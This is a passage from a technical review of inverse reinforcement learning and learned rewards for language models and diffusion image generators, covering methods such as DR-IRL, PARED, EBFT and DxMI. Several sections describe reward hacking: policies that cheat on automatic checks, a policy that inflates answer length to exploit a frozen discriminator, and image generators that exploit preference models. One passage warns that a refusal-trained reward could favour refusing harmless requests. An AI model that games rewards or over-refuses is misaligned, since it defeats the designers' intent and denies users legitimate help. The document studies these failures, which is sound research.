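A simpler way to combine the two signals is to add them. Damani and colleagues found that this made little difference to bug fixing but gave much worse results on Countdown-Code. An example with made-up scores shows why:

| Answer | Check | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
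| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the sum, a model that solves 20% of the puzzles honestly earns an average reward of 0.8, less than the 1.05 it would earn by cheating every time. With the product, it earns 0.12 honestly and 0.05 by cheating. Under the sum, honesty earns more than cheating only once the model can solve more than 45% of the puzzles, and by then it may have stopped trying to solve them honestly. In bug fixing, passing the tests with a rewrite is no easier than with a small edit, so even the sum favours small edits.

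The feature map had a large effect in story writing. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy responded by changing the length of its stories, which swung up and down during training. The judge's verdicts were also less favorable than when the discriminator read summaries. Gemini's summaries described each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality), with at most three sentences per heading, which removed length as a direct cue. For code, the feature map removed only the model's reasoning.

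Damani and colleagues list the choice of features as a limitation because it largely determines which properties the policy imitates. They also assume a fair number of demonstrations and a mostly sound check, and leave small datasets and noisy checks to later work.

### Safety rewards by category

Some teams train the reward first and then keep it fixed. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They were concerned that safety datasets contain many examples of common harms and few of rare ones, so their method, DR-IRL, uses 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, including insults, crime, physical harm and privacy. The model itself writes the demonstrations, each with a few short reasoning steps followed by a refusal.

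For each category, they train a separate reward model with the method of Li and colleagues, which raises the reward of the demonstration relative to the model's own answer. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards, with the advantage of each answer multiplied by a weight α. One factor in α depends on how much the model's answer differs from the demonstration. A text encoder compares the two answers piece by piece and gives a difference δ, and the factor is

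$$\alpha^{D} = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where δ̄ is the average difference in the category. The other factor depends in a similar way on the gap in reward between the demonstration and the model's answer. The paper calls prompts with a large αᴰ easy in one passage and speaks of concentrating on the hardest cases in another. By the formula, training gives more weight to prompts where the model's answer is further from the demonstration. The effect is mild: if δ̄ is 0.3 and δ lies between 0 and 1, the factor ranges only from 0.87 to 1.27.

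The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. StrongReject measures how well a model resists requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and 1 is the best score. The WildChat column shows the percentage of highly toxic requests from real conversations that the model refused. STAIR is an earlier safety-training method.

| Method | StrongReject, Llama | StrongReject, Qwen | WildChat, Llama | WildChat, Qwen |
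|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| SFT | 0.47 | 0.50 | 50.7 | 58.5 |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 0.85 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary reward model | 0.81 | 0.52 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GRPO, category rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 | 67.5 | 72.0 |
| DR-IRL (category rewards and weights) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 74.2 | 81.5 |

DR-IRL had the best score in every column, and its accuracy on school mathematics was slightly higher than the starting models'. It is harder to tell which part of the method was responsible, because the ordinary GRPO run used a different dataset, so the gain from category rewards also includes the effect of the new data. For Qwen, the weights raised the StrongReject score by 0.28, which is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment.

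Splitting the reward by category made a smaller difference. With a separate reward model for each of the seven categories, Llama scored 0.936 on StrongReject and refused 74.2% of the WildChat requests. With one reward model for all seven, it scored 0.918 and refused 71.5%. Using seven models took about 120 hours of GPU time, compared with about 100 for one.

The reward models ranked the demonstration above the model's own reply 91.1% of the time, more often than two existing reward models did, but only the new models had been trained to make this distinction. All the demonstrations end in a refusal, so a reward model could score well by rewarding any refusal, whether or not the request was harmful. The safety results in the table would improve even then. Detecting this problem would require a test with harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the mathematics and factual benchmarks don't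 provide. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their partly synthetic data may miss cultural cues and rare forms of attack, and that finer categories would raise the cost.

### Model sizes

The experiments with RARO used models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and those with VARL and DR-IRL used 3, 7 and 8 billion. Only RARO was tested closely enough at several sizes to suggest a trend, and the trend is mixed. On DeepMath, its lead over the best alternative without an automatic check grew from 3.6 points with the smallest model to 8.2 with the largest. It trailed training with the automatic check by 9.6, 6.7 and 8.7 points at the three sizes, so it didn't clearly catch up. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion one, both with RARO and with the automatic check, and Cai and colleagues have no firm explanation. They leave larger models, longer reasoning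 and models that already reason well to future work.

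## When the learned reward measures the wrong features

A discriminator gives higher scores to anything that is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's answers. That may include careful explanation, but also length, bullet points or a favourite phrase. Damani and colleagues found that their discriminator scored full stories mostly by length. High classification accuracy doesn't rule this problem out, because a feature like length can separate demonstrations from the policy's answers as well as the intended quality would.

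### Shortcuts in robotics

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using GAIL and camera images from 100 human demonstrations. The researchers then added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. The arm had no control over those positions, so the reward was little help in learning to lift, and the arm mostly failed. It did much better when its training attempts started from the same positions as the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to distinguish the two.

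The learned reward relies more on shortcuts as the robot improves. Early in training, the robot's clumsy movements are enough to distinguish it from the expert. Once it moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, so the reward depends on those.

Unlike the robot, a language model controls everything the discriminator reads. If the shortcut is length, the model can get more reward just by writing more.

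### A reward made from eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which makes such shortcuts easier to spot by giving the discriminator only eight named features. Two are scores from 1 to 10 that another language model, Gemma 3 27B, gives the answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. Five are the proportions of different topics in the answer, based on which words tend to occur together. The last is the number of tokens divided by 2,048.

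The discriminator is a logistic regression, so its log-odds are a weighted sum. With z₁ to z₈ as the features,

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = b + \sum_{i} w_i z_i + \sum_{i \le j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

The sums contain 44 terms, which are the features, their squares and the product of each pair. If the averages of all 44 terms are the same for the expert and the policy, the best such discriminator gives every answer a probability of 0.5. Since the reward is log D, every answer then gets the same reward, and training stops correcting the policy.

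GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, using the same prompts for both. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single policy is trained for both, and its prompt specifies the audience. A feature can therefore have different weights for adults and children without anyone setting them by hand.

### Good classification, modest selection

Wiliński and colleagues first tested the discriminators on answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen expert answer scores higher than a randomly chosen policy answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On prompts they had not used for fitting, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

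They then used the same scores to choose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the chosen answer with another of the 16, picked at random. It judged each pair in both orders. The researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties and left them out of the win rate. The chosen answer won 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children, or 58.2% overall. For adults, the 95% confidence interval includes 50%.

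A discriminator can have a high AUC and still be useless for selecting answers. Suppose all expert answers end with a question, only 20% of the policy's do, and the discriminator scores answers on that feature alone. The expert's answer scores higher in 80% of pairs and ties in the rest, so the AUC is 0.9 if ties count as half. Among 16 candidates from the policy, there is a 97% chance that at least one ends with a question, so the system can almost always find a high-scoring answer, but that answer needn't be better than the others.

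Selection can also fail when the discriminator uses the right feature. If every expert answer deserves a helpfulness score of 8 and every policy answer deserves a 6, the discriminator can reach an AUC of 1 but has no basis for choosing among the policy's answers. Wiliński and colleagues found that the 16 candidates were often similar and consider this a plausible reason for the modest win rate.

Another test suggests that the discriminators were also detecting which model wrote an answer. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the AUC for both audiences together fell from about 0.87 to 0.676. The difference could reflect quality rather than a shortcut, because GPT-5.1 may write better answers than GPT-OSS-20B even with neutral instructions. Either way, an AUC that compares two different models clearly overstates how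 much the discriminator has learned about writing for children or adults.

### Training with the reward

During training, Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminators as the policy changed. The table gives each model's win rate against its original version, again judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness marks, with no discriminator. In the DPO runs, the demonstrations were the preferred answers and saved answers from the original Qwen model were the rejected ones.

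| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, starting from the original | Qwen2.5-3B, starting from SFT | Gemma 3 4B, starting from the original | Gemma 3 4B, starting from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |

With Qwen, PARED after SFT did best for both audiences. With Gemma, PARED improved on SFT, mainly for children, but the direct reward did much better. The demonstrations were the same for both models, so weights learned from them can work better than a plain average for one model and worse for another.

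The success with Qwen is also hard to explain as better imitation. Gemini preferred the answers even though PARED training from the SFT model had made them less like the demonstrations in the eight features, raising the distance between the two sets of features from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on a standard measure.

All these win rates come from a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may favour a certain style or length. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain. Their confidence intervals reflect the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts, but not differences between judges or between training runs.

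### How the policy exploited length

The researchers also ran PARED from the Qwen SFT model with discriminators that they fitted once and then froze. The policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Its win rate against the original model fell from 79.0% before this training to 58.1%.

Length and squared length both had positive weights (2.57 and 2.75 for adults, 3.75 and 0.88 for children), so these terms kept rewarding longer answers. A negative weight on squared length could have made the score peak at the expert's usual length. For adults, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by more than ten. This estimate leaves out the products of length with other features, some of which were also large.

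By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the discriminator rated the policy's answer as more expert than the expert's in about 92% of pairs. An AUC near 0.5 can mean that the policy resembles the expert, but one far below 0.5 means that the policy exaggerates something the discriminator rewards.

Refitting prevented this. In the comparison run, the discriminators gave equal weight to the original data and to recent policy answers with matching demonstrations. When the policy's answers became too long, length no longer indicated an expert, so the discriminators could give it less weight. The average answer grew from 553 to 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate was 85.8%, as shown in the table above. In a direct comparison, the refitted policy beat the frozen one 84.2% of the time, so the judge evidently doesn't prefer longer answers without limit.

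Refitting mattered much less when the discriminators couldn't see length:

| Features | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The researchers evaluated the two feature sets separately, so the comparisons within each row are the most reliable. The results still suggest that a designer who knew to leave out length could have used frozen discriminators with little loss. The runs from the original model didn't show the same growth in length, so the problem may not appear in every test.

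### Over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* can happen with any learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised answers for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

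They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning (RL), the formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. The constants depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this means choosing from about 150 answers. At a KL divergence of 16, the gold score would be back at its starting value.

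Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so more optimisation never lowers it. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern. For example, the proxy may reward a feature that goes with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. Length in the frozen PARED run fits this description.

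More data delays the peak, and recent work estimates by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A learner with M comparisons knows something about at most 2M answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of those. A limit of K on the KL divergence also restricts how strongly it can favour its choice. They prove that the average gain Δ over the starting policy satisfies

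$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the recommended limit by only log 500 ≈ 6.2.

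They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noise-free comparisons, a formula based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. Only the larger proxies gave statistically significant evidence against the log M formula. They did not train a policy or use human preferences. Like Gao and colleagues, they learned rewards from comparisons, so the constants don't carry over to demonstrations.

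### What the usual remedies can't fix

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can go to exploit a mistake in the reward, but does not correct the mistake. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

The KL penalty can also be too weak to matter, as it was against cheating on Countdown-Code. PARED's coefficient was 0.01. If an adult answer starts with D = 0.5, adding 2.4 to its log-odds raises log D by about 0.6. That gain would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of about 60, while choosing the best of 8,192 answers produces a divergence of only about 8. A much larger coefficient would have slowed both the growth in length and any real improvement.

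Refitting removes the reward for a shortcut only after the policy has started to use it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. A refitted discriminator also faces the problem Żołna and colleagues identified, because irrelevant differences are the easiest to find once the policy is good.

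Żołna and colleagues' own solution was to show the discriminator examples that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first few frames of each attempt, before the robot has done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator can tell these examples apart, training adjusts it to make it worse at doing so. This worked well on their lifting and stacking tasks, but someone has to know where to find such examples. For text, the first words of an answer would be a poor choice because they may already show whether the model will refuse.

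Removing a feature works if the designer knows which one is causing the problem. Dropping length helped PARED's frozen runs, but a policy can't learn to be as brief as the expert from a discriminator with no length feature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length did not solve over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, and might make it worse.

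### Matching features without a discriminator

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, needs neither a discriminator nor a designer's list of features. It feeds each answer through a frozen copy of the starting model and uses the activity of three of the copy's layers as the feature map φ. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's answers and those of the demonstration. The reward for an answer ŷ, when the demonstration is y, is

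$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\big(\phi(y) - \bar\phi\big)$$

where φ̄ is the average for the model's other answers to the same prompt. The difference in brackets is the expert's features minus the learner's, as in the maximum-entropy gradient. Here it sets the reward's weights directly, and they change whenever the model's answers do.

Suppose length were the only feature, and it was 0.25 for the demonstration and averaged 0.7 for the model's answers. The reward would be −0.9 times an answer's length, so shorter answers would earn more. If the model's average fell below 0.25, the multiplier would become positive and longer answers would earn more. The policy therefore couldn't keep gaining by moving in one direction, whereas it did with PARED's frozen discriminators.

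Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. The table compares EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning on unit tests, using each method's best results. Lower cross-entropy is better because it means the model assigns higher probability to reference solutions it wasn't trained on.

| Method | Solved with one answer | Solved with at least one of 16 | Cross-entropy |
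|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Unit tests as reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

EBFT did slightly better than training on the tests, without running any of them. It also had a lower cross-entropy than SFT, even though SFT trains on that measure directly. The reported method adds some SFT loss to the feature-matching loss, but a version without the SFT loss still beat SFT on cross-entropy. When trained on raw code from GitHub, which has no tests to run, EBFT solved 54.8% of the benchmark problems with one answer, compared with 50.4% for SFT.

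The choice of feature network mattered surprisingly little. A network with random weights did only modestly worse, and a larger one with 7 billion parameters did about the same. Perhaps matching many properties at once matters more than which properties are matched. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters. Training compared continuations of only eight tokens, so it is unclear how well the method would work with longer ones. EBFT is also slower per update than SFT.

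If the features are rich enough, a policy can match all of their averages only by matching the expert's whole distribution. Jelassi and colleagues suspect that their features come close to this condition, but they don't prove it. A perfect match would reproduce the expert's habits and mistakes along with the intended quality. PARED's designers could see the weight on length and remove that feature, but EBFT has no named features for a designer to remove.

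A short list of named features has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out whatever its designer forgot. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that when a system maximises a score based on only some of the things people value, everything the score leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level if the optimisation settles down. The proof assumes that the score always rises with the features it counts, as when a policy maximises a frozen reward for length. Training a policy only to match the expert's averages creates less pressure to sacrifice other qualities, but it doesn't encourage the policy to learn them. If the demonstrations for children always explained difficult words, and the helpfulness mark didn't reflect this, PARED's reward would be the same with or without the explanations. Refitting couldn't correct the omission, because it changes only the weights on the eight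 features.

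## Learned rewards for image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. To train one, engineers add a known amount of noise to a photograph, and a neural network called the *denoiser* learns to predict the noise they added. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, sometimes 1,000 times.

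### Denoising as a decision process

Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, write one step of generation as

$$x_{t+1} = a_t x_t + \mu(x_t, t) + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here x₀ is pure noise, x_T is the finished picture, μ is the network's output, ε_t is fresh random noise, and a_t and σ_t are constants. The state is the noisy image together with its step number. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, which becomes the next state, so the transition is deterministic, as with text. The reward is a score for the finished picture, given at the end. Because ε_t is normally distributed, a program can compute the probability density of each action, and a policy gradient can raise or lower that density.

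A written answer contains all the actions that produced it, since the tokens are the actions, but a photograph doesn't show the denoising steps that could lead to it. Diffusion training constructs these steps by adding noise to the photograph in stages and reversing the order, and the denoiser learns to follow the resulting path from noise to picture. Yoon and colleagues therefore describe diffusion training as behaviour cloning. However, a generator does not need to follow this path if a shorter one leads to equally good pictures, so an IRL method can ignore the constructed steps and evaluate only the final picture.

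Cloning has its usual weakness here too. Running 1,000 steps is slow, so people often run a model with ten larger steps instead, and its intermediate images then drift away from those it saw in training. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, proved that a small training error guarantees little about the finished pictures. Take any property with a score between 0 and 1, such as whether a hand is well formed. In the worst case, a model with an arbitrarily small training error can produce pictures that almost all lack the property, because an early mistake leads to noisy images that hardly ever occur in training. If the error is below ε for every possible noisy image, the average score of the generated pictures differs from that of real ones by at most

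$$\varepsilon\, L_r\, \frac{e^{L_v}-1}{L_v}$$

L_v measures how sharply the correct denoising direction changes between neighbouring images, and L_r measures how sharply the score changes. With ε = 0.01, L_v = 3 and L_r = 10, the limit is 0.64, which is very loose for a score between 0 and 1. L_r can easily be large, since whether a hand looks right may depend on a few pixels.

### DxMI

Yoon and colleagues call their own method DxMI (Diffusion by Maximum Entropy IRL). It trains a sampler with few steps on a reward learned from photographs. The reward is −E(x), where E is the energy in an energy-based model of the photographs:

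$$q(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/\tau}}{Z}$$

With p as the distribution of real photographs and π as the distribution of the sampler's pictures, the objective is

$$\min_{q}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

Both KL divergences contain log Z, so the intractable normalising sum cancels. What remains, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[E(x)]\Big) + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

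where ℋ(π) is the entropy of the sampler's pictures. Minimising this over the energy lowers it for photographs and raises it for generated pictures, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Maximising it over the sampler favours pictures that have low energy and are varied. Earlier researchers had used the same objective with other generators, and Yoon and colleagues' contribution was to make it work with a diffusion model.

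The entropy term keeps the reward meaningful. Without it, the optimal sampler would produce only the picture with the lowest energy, and the method would behave much like a GAN. When the term is included, the optimal sampler for a given energy is q, the distribution that energy defines. If the sampler is optimal and matches the photographs, q must match them too. The energy then equals −τ log p(x) plus a constant, where p is the distribution of the photographs, so it doesn't fade as a refitted discriminator's score does.

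The entropy of the finished pictures is difficult to compute, because the probability of each picture is an integral over all the paths that could lead to it. Language models with hidden reasoning have the same problem. Yoon and colleagues replace this entropy with the entropies of the individual steps, which gives a bound on the original objective. For steps with normally distributed noise, maximising these entropies means learning how large each σ_t should be.

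Another difficulty is that calculating how a change in the first step affects the final energy requires tracing it through the whole chain. This takes a lot of memory, and the resulting gradients can explode or vanish. Dynamic programming avoids the problem with a value network V, which estimates the future cost from any intermediate image. Each round of training has four parts:

1. The sampler generates pictures, and the program keeps the intermediate images.
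2. Training lowers the energy of a batch of photographs and raises that of the generated pictures, with a penalty on large energies.
3. The value network learns to predict each intermediate image's cost from the value of the image that followed it.
4. For randomly chosen intermediate images, training adjusts the sampler's next step to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1}) + \tau \log \pi(x_{t+1}\mid x_t) + \frac{\tau}{2s_t^2}\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2\right]$$

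The last term discourages jumps that are large compared with the usual step size s_t. For images, the researchers also simplified the value network's targets by replacing their entropy and jump terms with a fixed "time cost" for each step.

They first tried the method on eight clusters of points in a plane. With five steps, the sampler came closer to the data than a standard diffusion model with 1,000 steps. Entropy hardly affected the samples, whose distance from the data was 0.068 with a moderate τ and 0.074 without entropy. It affected the energy much more. When used to distinguish data from random points, the energy had an AUC of 0.898 with entropy and 0.707 without. The best possible value is about 0.906. Similarly, an energy trained on photographs of intact products detected defective ones with an average AUC of 97.0% with entropy and 67.9% without.

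The standard measure for image generators is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). It passes real and generated pictures through InceptionV3, a network trained to classify photographs, and compares the means m and covariance matrices C of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, but a generator can score zero even if its images differ from the photographs in ways these statistics don't measure.

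The table lists FIDs on small images from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SFT-PG is an earlier IRL method that trains the sampler by policy gradient.

| Collection | Sampler | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original model | 1,000 | 3.21 |
| | Original model, shortened | 10 | 35.85 |
| | SFT-PG | 10 | 4.82 |
| | DxMI without entropy | 10 | 3.77 |
| | DxMI | 10 | 3.19 |
| ImageNet | Original model | 79 | 2.44 |
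| | Original model, shortened | 4 | 82.95 |
| | DxMI without entropy | 4 | 3.65 |
| | DxMI | 4 | 3.21 |

DxMI recovered almost all the quality lost by shortening the generation process. Yoon and colleagues credit its lead over SFT-PG to dynamic programming and entropy, but their tests suggest that a smaller design choice, the time cost, mattered at least as much. Without it, DxMI's FID on CIFAR-10 was 5.18, worse than SFT-PG's. On ImageNet, the four-step sampler also covered less of the variety in the photographs than the original model did. Its recall, which estimates the share of real pictures that resemble something the generator produces, was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for the original. The method can't train a single-step generator, and users can't change the number of steps after training.

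### Learning how to use a fixed denoiser

Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the denoiser unchanged and learn only the settings of the sampler, which engineers usually choose by trying many combinations. At each step, a small policy network looks at the noisy image and picks from a list of options. The researchers trained separate policies for three kinds of choice:

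- *Guidance* runs the denoiser with and without the label of the desired object and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The policy chooses by how much.
- *Noise injection* adds some fresh noise before a denoising step. The policy chooses the amount.
- *Renoising* sends the image back to an earlier, noisier stage. The policy chooses whether to do this and how far back to go.

Since nobody knows which choices an expert would make, the expert data are only photographs and copies of them with different amounts of noise. Training matches the distribution of the sampler's images to the distribution of these images at every noise level. A discriminator, retrained along with the policy, estimates the ratio of the two distributions. Bourdrez and colleagues' gradient formula uses this ratio as a reward, although they say they avoid learning one. The reward at each step is the ratio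 itself when training minimises KL(expert‖policy), and the logarithm of the ratio (the discriminator's log-odds), up to a constant, when it minimises KL(policy‖expert).

The ratio and log-odds rewards encourage different behaviour. An image ten times as common under the expert as under the policy gets a reward of 10 with the ratio and 2.3 with the log-odds. An image ten times as common under the policy gets 0.1 with the ratio and −2.3 with the log-odds. The ratio therefore strongly rewards covering neglected kinds of pictures but barely penalises implausible ones, while the log-odds penalise implausible pictures heavily. In the experiments, the ratio usually gave higher recall and the log-odds higher precision.

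The table compares FIDs with those of fixed settings, most of them tuned by hand or by systematic search. FFHQ is a collection of face photographs.

| Choice | Collection | Fixed settings | Policy trained on the ratio | Policy trained on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.38 |
| | FFHQ | 3.11 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Noise injection | CIFAR-10 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
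| | FFHQ | 2.56 | 2.53 | 2.49 |
| | ImageNet | 2.12 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| Renoising | CIFAR-10 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 3.21 |
| | ImageNet | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

Most of the differences are small, and neither method is consistently better. On FFHQ, the renoising policies had a worse FID than the fixed sampler. The clearest gain was on ImageNet, where they ran the denoiser about 52 times per picture, compared with 350 for the fixed sampler, and had a slightly better FID.

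The main advantage Bourdrez and colleagues claim is that training their policy takes less computation than searching for good settings. On ImageNet, training the policy took 161 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, while testing eight values for each of three settings would take 1,437 × 10¹⁸, almost as many as training the denoiser. But a smaller search, testing five values for each of two settings, would take only 70 × 10¹⁸. Running the policy also adds between 16% and 40% to the computation needed to generate each picture.

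### A discriminator in place of a preference model

FID can't serve directly as a reward for single pictures because it is computed over a large set of them. *AdaNAT* (2024) and *AdaGen* (2026) give this as a reason to train an adversarial reward model together with the policy. Text-to-image generators more commonly use a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pictures, such as PickScore, but they readily exploit these models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a wide range of rewards give high scores to unrealistic pictures full of visual defects. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes oversaturated colours and a monotonous style as other typical signs of this exploitation.

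Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, replaced the fixed reward with a discriminator. They started from Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), which uses *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards a picture. Generation is normally deterministic once the starting noise is chosen, so there are no random actions to reinforce. Flow-GRPO, an earlier method, adds randomness to each step without changing the overall distribution of pictures, then applies GRPO. Mao and colleagues generated 16 pictures per prompt. As with text, only comparisons between pictures for the same prompt matter, as *CANDOR* (2026) notes.

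The positive examples were not photographs. Another image generator, Qwen-Image, produced eight reference pictures for each prompt. Mao and colleagues used them in three ways:

- For preference rewards, they fine-tuned the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the references from SD3's pictures. They did this only when SD3's pictures scored higher on average than the references, which they took as a sign of reward hacking.
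- For prompts that ask for written words in the picture, they used an automatic reading check (OCR). Such a check can't be trained as a discriminator, so they combined it with a score for similarity to a reference picture.
- For a more general reward, they used DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. They froze it and trained a small classifier on its features, both for the whole picture and for random patches, with ten discriminator updates for each generator update.

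The DINOv2 classifier uses a hinge loss instead of the usual logistic loss. In theory, the best score under this loss is 1 for any picture more common among the references and −1 for any other, however small the difference. The score therefore doesn't estimate the log ratio that maximum-entropy IRL requires, although a small classifier with limited training will still give intermediate scores.

| Method | PickScore | Words read correctly |
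|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| SFT on the references | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial PickScore, or OCR with similarity | 22.78 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2 discriminator | 21.90 | 0.69 |

Models trained with the first two kinds of reward matched Flow-GRPO on the measure each was trained for. Human evaluators preferred their pictures to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time for quality with PickScore, and 85.3% of the time for aesthetics with OCR. The model trained with the DINOv2 discriminator was barely better than SFT at producing legible words, but evaluators preferred its pictures to SFT's more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics, and to SD3's 72.4% of the time for aesthetics.

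These percentages call for some caution because the paper describes the evaluation inconsistently. The main text describes 12 experts who made 12,000 judgments, while the appendix describes three experts per question and 300 judgments. The abstract gives the 70% figure for quality, but the introduction gives it for aesthetics. The direction of the results is consistent, but their precision is unclear.

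### Photographs and a fixed discriminator

Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a discriminator once to separate real ImageNet photographs from the starting model's pictures. They used its log-odds, the reward that follows from maximum-entropy theory, as a fixed reward with a KL penalty. Their coefficient λ is 1/β, so λ = 1 should lead to the distribution of the photographs, and larger values should overshoot it.

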